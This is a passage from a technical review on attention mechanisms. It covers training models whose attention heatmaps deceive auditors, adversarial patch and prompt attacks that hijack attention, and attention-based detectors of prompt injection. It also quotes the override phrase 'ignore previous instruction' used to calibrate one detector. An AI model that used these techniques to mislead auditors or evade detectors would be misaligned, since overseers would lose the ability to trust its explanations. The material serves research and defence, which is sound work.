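Pruthi and colleagues chose tasks in which the impermissible words carry information that a model needs to reach its best accuracy. One task is to tell surgeons from physicians by their biographies, where pronouns and titles such as "Ms." are impermissible. They removed nine tenths of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data to make gender a better predictor of occupation. Another task is to identify a person's gender, which they defined by the pronouns alone. In a sentiment task, they attached an unrelated Wikipedia sentence to each film review and made the entire review impermissible.

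The table gives accuracy, with the share of attention on impermissible words in brackets. The penalised models use $\lambda = 1$, and the BERT rows use the mean penalty.

| Task and model | Words removed | Words present, no penalty | Words present, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, word embeddings | 93.8% | 96.3% (51.4%) | 96.2% (1.3%) |
| Occupation, BiLSTM | 93.3% | 96.4% (50.3%) | 96.7% (under 0.01%) |
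| Occupation, BERT | 95.0% | 97.2% (13.9%) | 97.2% (under 0.001%) |
| Gender, word embeddings | 66.8% | 100% (99.2%) | 99.2% (0.8%) |
| Gender, BiLSTM | 63.3% | 100% (96.8%) | 100% (under 0.000001%) |
| Gender, BERT | 72.8% | 100% (80.8%) | 99.9% (under 0.001%) |
| Sentiment, word embeddings | 48.9% | 70.7% (48.4%) | 48.4% (8.7%) |
| Sentiment, BiLSTM | 49.1% | 76.9% (77.7%) | 61.0% (0.07%) |
| Sentiment, BERT | 50.4% | 90.8% (59.0%) | 90.6% (under 0.001%) |

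The first column shows that the penalised models still used the gender words on the gender task. Without those words, their accuracy would have fallen to about 63 to 73%, but it stayed above 99%. The occupation task provides weaker evidence, because removing the words lowers accuracy by only two or three points. Pruthi and colleagues also picked, from the versions saved during training, the one that most reduced attention to the gender words while staying within 2% of the original accuracy. That rule could have selected an occupation model that no longer used gender, but the penalised models lost almost no accuracy.

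The manipulation didn't always succeed. On sentiment, the two smaller models lost most of the accuracy they had gained from the review. On a fourth task, predicting university admission from reference letters, the penalised BiLSTM scored 74.2%, slightly below the 74.7% of a model without the impermissible ranks and percentiles. The BiLSTM had probably stopped using them, in which case its heatmap was accurate.

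Habacker, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Reproducing Learning to Deceive With Attention-Based Explanations*, retrained the models with five random seeds each for every task except reference letters, whose data are private, and confirmed the main results. Pruthi and colleagues had guessed that the smaller sentiment models lacked capacity, but models with embeddings two and four times as large did no better. Habacker and colleagues suggest instead that the sentiment task leaves no substitutes, whereas an occupation model can still use words such as "Mark" that reveal a person's gender. But substitutes alone can't explain the successes, because the models trained without the gender words had the same substitutes and did worse.

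### Whether people believed it

Pruthi and colleagues showed biographies, predictions and heatmaps from the BiLSTM occupation models to three graduate students who did not know about the project. Each student saw 50 examples from each of three models and judged whether gender had influenced the prediction. All three models were about 96% accurate and relied on gender.

With ordinary attention, the students said yes for 66% of the predictions. They never said yes with the penalised model or with a model trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's loss. On a scale from 1 to 4, the students' trust in the heatmaps was 3.00 for ordinary attention, 2.67 for the penalised model and 1.00 for the model trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's loss. The penalised model's misleading heatmaps still highlighted words like "medicine", which look like good reasons for the prediction.

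Three students are far too few to estimate how often auditors would be fooled, and Habacker and colleagues left the study out of their replication for that reason. The students also agreed almost perfectly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.97, where 1 is complete agreement), possibly because they all followed the obvious rule of answering yes when a gender word was highlighted. The study is best read as showing that readers with no other information trust a heatmap.

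### How the hidden information gets through

A recurrent encoder can copy information about a word into the hidden states of neighbouring words before attention is applied. To check this, Pruthi and colleagues set the penalised BiLSTM's attention on the pronouns to exactly zero in the gender task. The model still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly, because the hidden states around the pronouns already contained information about them.

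The model that attends directly to word embeddings has no such route, and the same operation cut its accuracy to about 50%, which is chance on this task. The model had still been using the pronouns through the little attention they received, and their embedding vectors had grown much longer during training to compensate. Most of that growth must be in directions that don't affect the attention score, or the score would change too. Kobayashi and colleagues' measure, which multiplies each weight by the length of its vector, should detect this manipulation but would not detect the one in the recurrent model.

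For BERT, Pruthi and colleagues tried to block the first route. They added masks in every layer so that permissible and impermissible words could attend only to words in their own group. Only the classification token, a marker at the start of the text whose final vector determines the prediction, could attend to both groups, and no other token could attend to it.

These masks stop gender information from leaking into words like "medicine", but they still let the classification token attend to the gender words directly. Habacker and colleagues learned from the original team that the penalty covered only the last of BERT's twelve layers. The classification token could attend to the pronouns in any of the first eleven and carry the result upward through its residual connection. This is probably how BERT kept its accuracy so easily. If so, an auditor who looked at every layer might have seen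 this attention, and the BERT result is weaker evidence than the near-zero figures suggest. Hiding the words from the whole network would require a penalty on all 144 heads.

### Translation and other sequence tasks

Pruthi and colleagues also trained recurrent encoder-decoders to attend to the wrong source words. The impermissible position is that of the source word corresponding to the current output word, so it changes with every output word. The trained decoder computes its weights from its own states at each step, so the misleading heatmap covers a whole output that the model generated itself. None of the experiments that overwrote weights produced such a heatmap.

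The manipulation worked well on three artificial tasks in which the correct alignment is known exactly: copying a random sequence, reversing it, and swapping each pair of neighbours. With $\lambda = 1$, attention on the correct source positions fell from over 94% to at most 0.03%. Accuracy was 99.8% for reversing and swapping. Copying averaged 92.9%, slightly worse than with uniform attention, but the standard deviation over five runs was more than 10 points. Habacker and colleagues got 99.9% on copying, so the lower average probably reflects an unlucky run.

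English-to-German translation of image captions was harder. An automatic alignment tool supplied the word pairs, and all figures are averages over five runs.

| Attention | BLEU | Attention on aligned words | BLEU, repeated | Attention on aligned words, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.4 | 20.6% | 24.9 | 24.5% |
| Penalised, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 23.7 | 7.0% | 24.3 | 16.8% |
| Penalised, $\lambda = 1$ | 20.6 | 1.1% | 21.1 | 1.4% |
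| Uniform | 18.5 | 5.9% | 18.4 | 6.0% |
| None | 14.9 | 0% | 15.9 | 0% |

Pruthi and colleagues conclude that their method reduces attention on the aligned words while retaining the original performance. This is reasonable for the mild penalty, because the loss of 0.7 BLEU is smaller than the variation between runs and attention on the aligned words fell almost to the level of uniform weights. But in the replication, the mild penalty removed only about a third of that attention, so the heatmap was much less misleading.

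With the strong penalty, the model lost 3.8 BLEU, too much to say that it "retained" its translation quality. The loss is more than 60% of the advantage that ordinary attention has over uniform attention, and the replication found nearly the same loss. Still, it is interesting that a model that avoids the aligned words translates better than one that attends to all words equally.

BLEU also measures something different from the definitions for overwritten weights, because two models can write different sentences and get the same score. The translation results are about how well a model with misaligned attention can translate, so they don't establish that the original translations could have come with different heatmaps.

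The misleading patterns varied with the random seed. Some models attended one or two positions away from the correct word, which suggests that the encoder had passed information about the word to a neighbouring position. Others put all their attention on the first hidden state, which makes them resemble a model without attention, but they performed better than one. In preliminary experiments, a few still did so with their attention switched off after training, so attention can evidently help a model learn even if the finished model does not need it.

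### Why ordinary training rarely does this

If accurate models with misleading attention exist, ordinary training could in principle produce them by accident. Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* why this usually doesn't happen, at least in LSTM sequence-to-sequence models.

On one account, training has two stages. At the start, attention is nearly uniform, so the model processes the source sentence as little more than a bag of words. It can still learn which source words tend to occur with which output words, much as IBM Model 1, a statistical translation method from 1993, did with counts. Once the model has learned that a source word translates to the right output word, attending to the source word lowers the loss, so the attention weights start to shift toward it.

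To test this, they took a model whose attention they had frozen at uniform throughout training, and measured the probability that it would give the correct output word if it put all its attention on a single source position. On a German-to-English dataset, the position to which a normal model attended most was among the top 5% by this measure for 36% of output words, compared with about 7% by chance. The frozen model had therefore learned much of what attention requires, although it had not learned where to attend.

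Whoever chooses the training data can interfere with attention without changing the loss function. Snell and colleagues trained models to copy sequences that each contained the same 40 words in a different order, so co-occurrence gave no information about which input word matched which output word. The models failed to learn the task from some of 20 random starting points. They always succeeded when each sequence contained 40 words drawn from a vocabulary of 60. Combining eight attention heads also helped, because only one head needed a lucky starting point.

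The account assumes that information about a word stays in that word's hidden state. Snell and colleagues show that this assumption fails in a toy task, where a sequence of 40 words counts as positive if it contains one particular keyword. They trained an LSTM on the task with uniform attention. At first, the keyword's hidden state carried the strongest signal. After long training, the last hidden state carried the strongest signal, and the keyword's state was no better than average.

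This helps to explain how Pruthi and colleagues' recurrent models kept their accuracy. In ordinary training, attention settles on an informative word early, while the information is still at that word's position. A penalty that keeps attention off the word gives the encoder time to learn to move the information to other positions, and moving it reduces the task loss.

However, an adversary can't choose just any attention pattern. Snell and colleagues' LSTM models learned to copy a sequence within 300 training steps but always failed to learn a fixed random reordering. The researchers attribute this to a built-in bias toward attention that moves steadily through the source. If that bias carries over to adversarial training, a heatmap shifted by one word should be much easier to produce than an arbitrary one.

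### Training for appearances since 2025

Nobody appears to have repeated Pruthi and colleagues' experiment on a large generative model. In the closest recent work, *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough*, He and Hu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model from 2023, to make its attention look responsive to examples in the prompt. They did this to stress-test the measure, not to deceive anyone.

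One experiment gave the model the same question after two sets of worked examples, one with correct labels and one with shuffled labels, and measured how much the last token's attention differed between the two. This distance reaches its maximum of $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.414$ only when every head puts all its weight on one token, and that token differs between the two prompts. Adding the distance to the training objective raised it from 0.516 to 1.413. Attention became extremely sharp, but it went to formatting and the text of the examples instead of their labels. On held-out questions, the model was still no more accurate after correctly labeled examples than after shuffled ones.

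Training the model to inflate its attention lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 0.371 to 0.279, where guessing gives 0.25. The evidence that behaviour didn't follow attention is also mixed. Correct examples gave almost no benefit on the held-out questions in any of the fine-tuned models, so those questions could hardly reveal a change. On a simpler task with arbitrary labels, correct examples beat swapped ones by 35 percentage points in the model with inflated attention, compared with 31 before fine-tuning and 19 after ordinary fine-tuning. He and Hu are right that the attention measure can reach its maximum without a matching gain in behaviour, but on that task the model could still learn from examples.

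Training can falsify several kinds of explanation besides attention. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) notes that Heo and colleagues did this in 2019 with Grad-CAM, which builds heatmaps from gradients. LIME and SHAP have a different weakness. They estimate each input's importance by altering inputs and observing the output, but the altered inputs often don't resemble real data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains that a model can discriminate on real cases but behave differently on these artificial ones, so the explanation doesn't reveal the discrimination. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) reproduced this attack and found that a metric called AXE always scored the correct explanation above the manipulated ones. An auditor can use LIME or SHAP as a second check on a suspicious heatmap, but a determined developer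 can train a model to mislead those methods too.

Training can also make a model's explanations more accurate. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained language models to state which features of an input had influenced their answers, using the models' responses to modified inputs as the standard. The explanations often matched a model's current behaviour better than that of the earlier version that had supplied the training examples, and they continued to track the behaviour when other training changed it. This worked as long as the training explanations stayed sufficiently correlated with the model's behaviour, and a developer who wanted to hide that behaviour would have reason to break the correlation.

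## How can a crafted input redirect attention?

A person who can only supply input to a trained model has less power over it than a developer who can retrain it. They can still draw attention away from the rest of the input by adding something that gets a high attention score.

### How much weight one token can take

Suppose 99 tokens each have an attention score of 0 and an attacker adds one token with a score of 5. Since $e^5 \approx 148$, the new token gets $148/(148+99)$, or about 60%, of the weight. The weight on each other token falls from 1.01% to 0.40%.

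If the other tokens' scores and vectors stay the same, adding a token with weight $w$ and vector $u$ shifts the context vector $c$ by $w(u-c)$. As with deleting a token, the shift is small when $u$ is close to $c$.

Long inputs offer only weak protection. Among 9,999 tokens with a score of 0, a token with a score of 5 gets 1.5% of the weight, but raising its score to 9.6 increases its share to 60%. The attacker needs to add only about 2.3 to the score to keep the same share each time the input becomes ten times longer. The attacker can also use several tokens with lower scores, since ten tokens with a score of 2.7 together get as much weight as one with a score of 5.

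### Bounded and unbounded scores

How high an attacker can push a score depends partly on the scoring function. Bahdanau and colleagues' additive score is $v^\top \tanh(W s + U h)$, and tanh always lies between −1 and 1. The score therefore can't exceed the sum of the absolute values in the parameter vector $v$:

$$|e| \le \lVert v \rVert_1 = \sum_i |v_i|$$

Two scores can differ by at most twice this sum, whatever the input. If the sum is 2.5, no token among 100 can get more than 60% of the weight. But training determines $v$, and nothing keeps the sum that small. If $v$ has 1,000 components with an average absolute value of 0.01, the sum is 10, so two scores can differ by up to 20 and one token can get nearly 500 million times the weight of another.

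Recurrent hidden states are also bounded. Every component of an LSTM's state lies between −1 and 1, so the dot product of two 500-dimensional states lies between −500 and 500. This limit is too far above 5 to stop an attacker, so bounded scores alone are a poor reason to expect recurrent models to be robust.

In a transformer, the attention score is the length of the query times the length of the key times the cosine of the angle between them, divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$. Doubling the length of a key therefore doubles its score, and the dot product itself does not limit how large the score can get.

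Layer normalisation does set one. It subtracts the mean of a vector's components and divides by their standard deviation, so a $d$-dimensional vector ends up with length $\sqrt d$ however large it was before. An attacker can then raise a score only by changing the vector's direction. Leaving out the learned scale and shift that usually follow, the largest possible score is

$$\frac{\sigma\, d}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

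where $\sigma$ is the largest singular value of $W_Q W_K^\top$, the most that the query and key matrices together can stretch a vector. In a model 768 dimensions wide with 64-dimensional keys, this comes to $96\sigma$. Layer normalisation therefore prevents runaway scores but leaves ample room for an attack, and its learned shift can even help the attacker.

### How Attention-Fool works

Lovisotto and colleagues designed their 2022 attack, Attention-Fool, for image transformers with dot-product attention. The attacker knows the model's parameters and controls one small patch of the image.

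An ordinary attack adjusts the patch by following the gradient of the model's classification loss. This gradient reaches the patch through both the values and the attention weights, but in most of the layers that Lovisotto and colleagues measured, the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller. This is because the softmax changes a weight $\alpha$ by only $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ per unit of score, so a token with a weight of 0.001 passes back almost no gradient, even if a much higher score would let it dominate. As a result, the attack mostly changes what the patch contributes and does little to increase the attention it receives.

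Attention-Fool therefore adds an objective for the scores before the softmax. For one head with $n$ queries, the attacker maximises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{q_j \cdot k_*}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

where $k_*$ is the key at the patch's position. The full attack combines this average over all heads and layers, with more emphasis on those that are easiest to redirect. A variant counts only the query of the classification token.

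Lovisotto and colleagues ran a simulation with random inputs to find out when one key can receive nearly all the attention from most queries. They counted an attack as successful if at least 95% of the queries put at least 99% of their attention weight on the chosen key. Attacks succeeded with smaller changes when the query and key matrices had larger weights, when the vectors had more dimensions, and when the mean of the inputs was further from zero.

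A short calculation accounts for all three. In the simulation, every input component has mean $\mu$ and variance 1, the query matrix multiplies inputs by $-w$, and the key matrix multiplies them by $w$. If the attacker moves one token by $\epsilon$ in each of its $d$ components, toward the queries, its score rises on average by

$$\sqrt{d}\; w^2 \mu\, \epsilon$$

The standard deviation of this rise across queries is $w^2\epsilon$. With $d = 256$ and $\mu = 1$, the average rise is 16 times the standard deviation, so a single move raises the score for practically every query. With $\mu = 0$, the same move raises the score for about half the queries and lowers it for the others.

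Trained image models seem to meet these conditions. In the first layer of ViT-B, a standard image transformer, the largest singular value of the combined query and key matrices was 0.8 before training and 61 after. In DeiT-B, which has the same architecture but was trained differently, the trained value was 175. Lovisotto and colleagues add that the learned shift in layer normalisation usually moves the inputs away from zero, which separates the queries from the keys.

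### Results on classifiers and detectors

Lovisotto and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a 16-by-16-pixel patch in the top left corner. The patch covered 0.5% of a 224-pixel image and 0.17% of a 384-pixel one. The table gives accuracy under the variant of the attack that targets the classification token.

| Model | No attack | Ordinary attack | With attention objective |
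|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (no attention) | 80.6% | 49.0% | – |
| ViT-B, 224 pixels | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, 384 pixels | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B, 224 pixels | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, 384 pixels | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

In every row, the ordinary attack caused most of the accuracy loss. The attention objective removed most of ViT-B's remaining accuracy but made almost no difference to DeiT-B at the higher resolution. An earlier objective, which maximised the attention weights after the softmax, left ViT-B with 17.5% accuracy on the smaller images. This attack was weaker than one that ignores attention, as expected from the argument about gradients.

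In *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde (2021) attacked image classifiers by changing one patch, or token, using an objective that did not target attention. They placed the patch where the gradient was largest. The attack reduced a vision transformer's accuracy to 13.6% and that of ResNet-101, a convolutional network, to 49.5%. A transformer's failure after a change to one token is therefore weak evidence that the attack worked by redirecting attention.

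The object detector DETR, which passes the output of a convolutional network to a transformer, provides better evidence. Lovisotto and colleagues targeted only the attention in the transformer's first layer. They measured mean average precision, a score out of 100 for how well a model finds and locates objects, and excluded objects that the patch mostly covered. The version built on ResNet-101 scored 54.4 on clean images and 31.8 under the ordinary attack. When the attacker optimised only attention and ignored the model's output, the score fell to 2.1. Drawing attention to one token out of at least 625 was enough to suppress nearly all detections elsewhere in the image.

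The effect was smaller in the version of DETR built on ResNet-50, which scored 53.0 on clean images, 34.9 under the ordinary attack and 29.5 when the attacker optimised attention alone. With the smallest patch, optimising attention alone was no more effective there than the ordinary attack. Lovisotto and colleagues suspect that DETR's first layer is fragile because the convolutional network feeds it very large activations. A patch built to attract attention also has an unusual value vector, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of attending to the patch from the effect of the patch's value vector.

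### Why deformable attention resisted, and how attackers adapted

Alam, Alouani and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches*, found that attacks of this kind barely affected detectors with deformable attention, even with a larger patch. Deformable attention was designed to save computation by having each query attend to only a few locations, for example four, instead of the whole image.

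Alam and colleagues explain that even the most popular location is out of reach for many queries, and that each query's choice of locations depends on its own features. The equations suggest a more basic reason. A query with features $z$ predicts both the offsets $\Delta p$ to its chosen locations and the scores for them:

$$\Delta p = U z, \qquad e = U' z$$

No key appears in either equation, so moving a patch's key toward the queries achieves nothing. The patch has to change the queries' own features, through the convolutional network underneath or through earlier attention layers. (The comparison may also flatter deformable attention a little, because Alam and colleagues describe the older attacks as maximising weights, whereas Attention-Fool maximises scores.)

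Their own attacks manipulate the offsets, which they call pointers. In the most effective attack, one patch steers the pointers toward a second patch containing noise designed to make the detector fail. On 40 test images from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, average precision dropped to 0% with patches covering less than 1% of the image. A system that tracks pedestrians with seven cameras also fell to 0% on its accuracy measure. It could fail even when only some of the views contained patches, because its pointers run between cameras.

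Attacks that ignored the detector's loss and only moved the pointers and raised their scores also worked, but they needed larger patches. Models with more attention layers were harder to attack. Deformable attention thus removes the weakness that Attention-Fool exploits, but attackers can target its pointers instead.

### Vision-language and reasoning models

The same idea has since spread to models that generate text. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes how an input can target attention by drawing it to misleading content or suppressing attention to useful content.

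In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied slightly altered images that make a vision-language model give a fixed reply, such as "Sorry, I cannot assist with it." An image optimised for one question often stopped working when a user asked another. In InternVL-2.5, they found that the attack carried over to a new question when the reply still attended mainly to the image, and failed when it no longer did.

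They then added an objective that rewards attention to the image over attention to the question. The table gives the percentage of replies that exactly matched the attacker's text.

| Model | Question type | Ordinary attack | With attention objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-2.5 | Same question | 92.8% | 97.8% |
| InternVL-2.5 | Unrelated question | 3.5% | 95.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Unrelated question | 23.8% | 67.4% |
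| Qwen2.5-VL | Unrelated question | 1.6% | 66.2% |

The full method includes other changes, so Wang and colleagues also tested it with each part removed separately. Without the attention objective, success on unrelated questions fell from 99.6% to 14.0% for one target reply on InternVL-2.5, while success on the original question stayed at 100%. Redirecting attention was evidently unnecessary for fooling the model on the original question, but it greatly helped the attack work on other questions. Attacks on safety training also use attention objectives.

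Reasoning models write out long chains of steps before answering, so an attacker also has to keep attention on one phrase over thousands of tokens. If a ten-token phrase has the same attention scores as everything else in a 10,000-token text, it gets 0.1% of the attention weight. To hold 10%, its scores would have to be about 4.7 higher than the rest.

In *Chatter Attack*, Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) added text to prompts to make reasoning models open with a phrase of doubt and then keep reconsidering. The attack is meant to waste the provider's computing power. In successful attacks, later reasoning steps attended more to the opening phrase, which the model itself generated, than they did in failed attacks.

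Miao and colleagues made that attention one of three objectives. On school mathematics problems, the average answer from a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 grew from 424 tokens to 13,346, about 31.5 times as long, and the model's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 70.4%. The larger QwQ-32B wrote only 3.3 times as much on the same problems. When attack prompts made up a tenth of the traffic on a test server, all users waited longer for a reply to start.

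These totals reflect all three objectives, so they don't isolate the effect of attention. A version for attackers who can't see inside the model had to replace the attention objective with one based on output probabilities, and it still lengthened answers by up to 18.5 times. Attention to the opening phrase may help sustain the doubt, or may only result from it.

### Detecting attacks from attention

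If attacks disturb attention in a consistent way, defenders can watch for the disturbance. *Attention Tracker* measures attention to the original instruction from the last token of the prompt, just before the model replies. To choose which heads to watch, it added a simple "ignore previous instruction" attack to each of 30 random sentences and kept the heads whose attention to the instruction dropped by a wide margin under attack.

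In Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, only about 0.3% of heads qualified under the best setting, and using them gave an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.821 for all heads together. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input, so 0.5 is chance. Across five models and two sets of short prompts, the scores ranged from 0.97 to 1.00.

*Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* repeated the test in October 2026 on agents, which read emails, web pages and other data through software tools. Its trained classifier, AttnDA, gives each attention head a positive or negative weight. The table shows AUROC averaged over five models.

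| Test data | Tracker, heads chosen on artificial sentences | Tracker, heads chosen on similar data | AttnDA, trained on similar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (short prompts) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent (tool results) | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo (multi-step tasks) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

On AgentDojo, the original detector did little better than chance, probably partly because the inputs are long. If all tokens have equal attention scores, a 20-token instruction gets 40% of the attention when 30 tokens of data follow it, but only 1% when 2,000 tokens follow. *Attention Tracker* reported that length made little difference, but AgentDojo's inputs are much longer than the short prompts on which the detector did well.

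AttnDA's score of 0.94 is encouraging but uncertain, because the AgentDojo test had only 51 samples. The classifier also depended on training on similar attacks, and scored only 0.62 to 0.65 on AgentDojo after training on other data. Even so, the comparison suggests that attention patterns contain useful information that a single average discards. *AlignSentinel* (2026) makes the same criticism of *Attention Tracker* and trains its classifier on attention between individual tokens, across all layers and heads.

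### Does the shift in attention cause the attack?

*Attention Tracker* attributes the success of prompt injection to this shift in attention, which it calls the distraction effect. Its main evidence is that the types of attack that succeeded more often also drew more attention away from the instruction. But the paper compares only a handful of attack types, and a strongly worded command could both lower attention to the instruction and change the answer without one causing the other. Under softmax, the instruction's share of attention drops whenever a head gives an added command a high score, even if that command doesn't affect the model's answer.

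High AUROC scores also don't settle the causal claim about whether the model obeys an injected command, because they measure how well a detector recognises that the command is present.

The agent results are also evidence against a general distraction effect. In the small model Qwen2-1.5B, 41.7% of heads gave the instruction a *larger* share of attention when an AgentDojo input contained an attack. The sample was too small to establish the direction of change for about a quarter of the heads. Even so, the pattern was very different from the one on short prompts and emails, where nearly all the useful heads shifted attention away from the instruction.

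A direct test would leave the injected text in place and restore the affected heads' normal attention weights. If the shift is the cause, the model should return to its original task. Wang and colleagues' ablation is closer to a causal test than the detection results are, but it removed attention only from the attacker's objective and did not change the model's computation. It shows that targeting attention helps find images that work across questions, though those images may also differ in other ways that matter.

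A detector can rely on a shift in attention even if we don't know whether the shift makes the attack succeed, but this question matters much more once attackers adapt to the detector. If an attack depends on the shift, hiding it should make the attack fail more often. If the shift is only a side effect, an attacker may be able to restore a normal pattern without weakening the attack much. *BASIS* (2026) tests its attention-based detector against attackers who optimise the injected text both to control the model and to escape detection.

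## Are recurrent or self-attention models easier to attack?

In the best-known comparison, from 2019, recurrent models were easier to fool than self-attention models on nearly every test. Later experiments with small recurrent classifiers mostly gave the same result, but the strongest attacks now fool both kinds of model almost every time. It is still unclear how much of the original gap came from self-attention itself.

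### Hsieh and colleagues' experiments

Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, attacked three classifiers of Yelp reviews: a BiLSTM with attention, a pre-trained BERT, and a three-layer BERT trained from scratch, which they included to isolate the effect of pre-training. For each attack, they took 100 sentences that all the models classified correctly and tried to change the predicted label by replacing one word.

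The attacks differ in how they choose which word to replace. One tries synonyms for each word in turn. Another replaces the word that has the highest or lowest attention weight, averaged over the heads in BERT's first layer. The greedy attack blanks out each word to find the one that affects the prediction most, then tries replacements for it. A constrained version looks for the replacement that changes the model's own sentence vector least.

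Hsieh and colleagues repeated the attacks on MultiNLI, an entailment task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They left the small BERT out of this test because it was not accurate enough. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | Sentiment, LSTM | Sentiment, BERT | Sentiment, BERT without pre-training | Entailment, LSTM | Entailment, BERT |
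|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 17.8 | 9.2 |
| Synonyms | 27 | 6 | 15 | 63 | 56 |
| Lowest attention | 16 | 11 | 32 | 57 | 53 |
| Highest attention | 62 | 17 | 35 | 78 | 54 |
| Greedy | 79 | 52 | 53 | 95 | 75 |
| Greedy, constrained | 78 | 50 | 53 | 95 | 75 |

The greedy attack's results are the best evidence that architecture affects vulnerability, because the attack succeeded about equally often on BERT with and without pre-training. The one exception to the ranking is that replacing the word with the lowest attention weight fooled the small BERT twice as often as the LSTM.

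The large gap for the highest-attention attack is harder to interpret. The LSTM's only attention layer comes just before the prediction, but BERT has many more layers after its first one. BERT's first-layer attention may be a poor guide to its weak spots, since the greedy attack found them three times as often.

The human ratings weaken the comparison further. Raters agreed with the true label for 68.8% of the examples that the constrained attack produced against BERT, but for only 52.1% of those against the LSTM, which is about what guessing would give, so many of the "successful" attacks on the LSTM must have changed or obscured the review's meaning. If the raters saw only successful attacks, multiplying the success rates by these percentages gives adjusted success rates of roughly 41% for the LSTM and 34% for BERT. That 7-point gap is too small to mean much with 100 sentences.

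For translation, Hsieh and colleagues compared an LSTM they trained themselves with a public pretrained transformer. Changing up to three input words made a chosen keyword appear in the output for 27.5% of sentences with the LSTM and 10.5% with the transformer. In a separate test, one typo per sentence cut the LSTM's BLEU score from 25.1 to 13.4 and the transformer's from 34.9 to 26.0.

### Why self-attention might limit the damage

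Hsieh and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. It starts with a single attention head, whose score between positions $i$ and $j$, leaving out the usual scaling, is

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q W_K^\top x_j$$

Suppose an attacker changes only word $m$, by adding a vector $\Delta$ of length at most $\delta$ to $x_m$. At every other position $i$, only the score for word $m$ changes, and it changes by

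$$x_i^\top u, \qquad u = W_Q W_K^\top \Delta$$

The vector $u$ is the same for all positions, so the change is large only where $x_i$ lies roughly along $u$. The proof then assumes that the vectors $x_i$ are spread uniformly over a sphere of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. The squares of a vector's $d$ components add up to 1, so its squared component in any fixed direction averages $1/d$. It follows that

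$$\mathbb{E}\,|x_i^\top u| \le \frac{C\delta}{\sqrt d}, \qquad C = \lVert W_Q \rVert\, \lVert W_K \rVert$$

By Markov's inequality, the probability that a score changes by $\epsilon$ or more is at most $C\delta/(\epsilon\sqrt d)$. With $d = 768$ and $C = \delta = 1$, the average change is at most 0.036, so changing the word would barely affect the scores at most positions.

A simple recurrent network computes each state from the current word and the previous state, $z_i = \sigma(Ax_i + Bz_{i-1})$, so changing one word alters every later state. In Hsieh and colleagues' sentiment analysis experiments, a one-word attack moved the LSTM's internal vectors by an average of 83% of their length, compared with 56% for BERT.

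But the argument compares the *size* of the change in one architecture with the *number* of positions affected in the other. Changes in a recurrent network can also be tiny. For example, if $\sigma$ is tanh and $B$ at least halves the length of every vector, at most about 3% of a change remains after five more words.

The assumptions are also doubtful for real transformers. Layer-normalised vectors have a length of about $\sqrt d$, not 1, which cancels the factor of $1/\sqrt d$ in the bound. The vectors are not spread evenly in all directions either, and Attention-Fool exploits this unevenness. The theorem covers only the scores at the other positions in one layer. It leaves out the new word's own query and value, and how the change propagates through later layers.

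### No finite Lipschitz constant

A function is Lipschitz if there is a constant $K$ such that moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than $K$ times that distance. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard dot-product self-attention has no such constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

One-dimensional inputs are enough to see why. With $N$ inputs and a score of $a x_i x_j$, position $i$ outputs a weighted average $f_i$ of all the inputs. At $x_i = 0$ every score is 0, so all the weights are equal, and the derivative is

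$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i} = a\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1, \dots, x_N) + \frac1N$$

The variance has no upper limit, so the derivative has none either. Suppose $a = 1$ and the inputs are 0, 10 and −10. Changing the first input from 0 to 0.01 moves its output from 0 to about 0.67. If the other two inputs are 100 and −100, the same change moves the output to about 57.

This result is compatible with Hsieh and colleagues' theorem, which bounds the average change in a score for inputs of a fixed length. Kim and colleagues consider the worst-case change in the output over inputs of any size, and a layer that responds weakly to most changes can still respond strongly to a few.

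Kim and colleagues point out that dot-product attention is Lipschitz when its inputs are bounded. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, showed that the constant then grows no faster than the square root of the sequence length, so a text 100 times as long can make it at most about ten times as large. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) adds that a language model has finitely many possible inputs, which are therefore bounded. Dot-product attention is still not Lipschitz on unbounded inputs, as the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) confirms, but this mainly matters to engineers who need a guarantee for all inputs. Kim and colleagues designed a version of attention for them that scores by distance instead of dot product and has a finite constant.

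The proof also doesn't show that recurrent models are safer. A tanh network has a finite constant for any fixed length, but if $B$ can stretch a vector by a factor of 1.5, the standard bound after 50 words is more than 600 million, which is too loose to be a useful guarantee against an attacker.

### Attacking a whole output sequence

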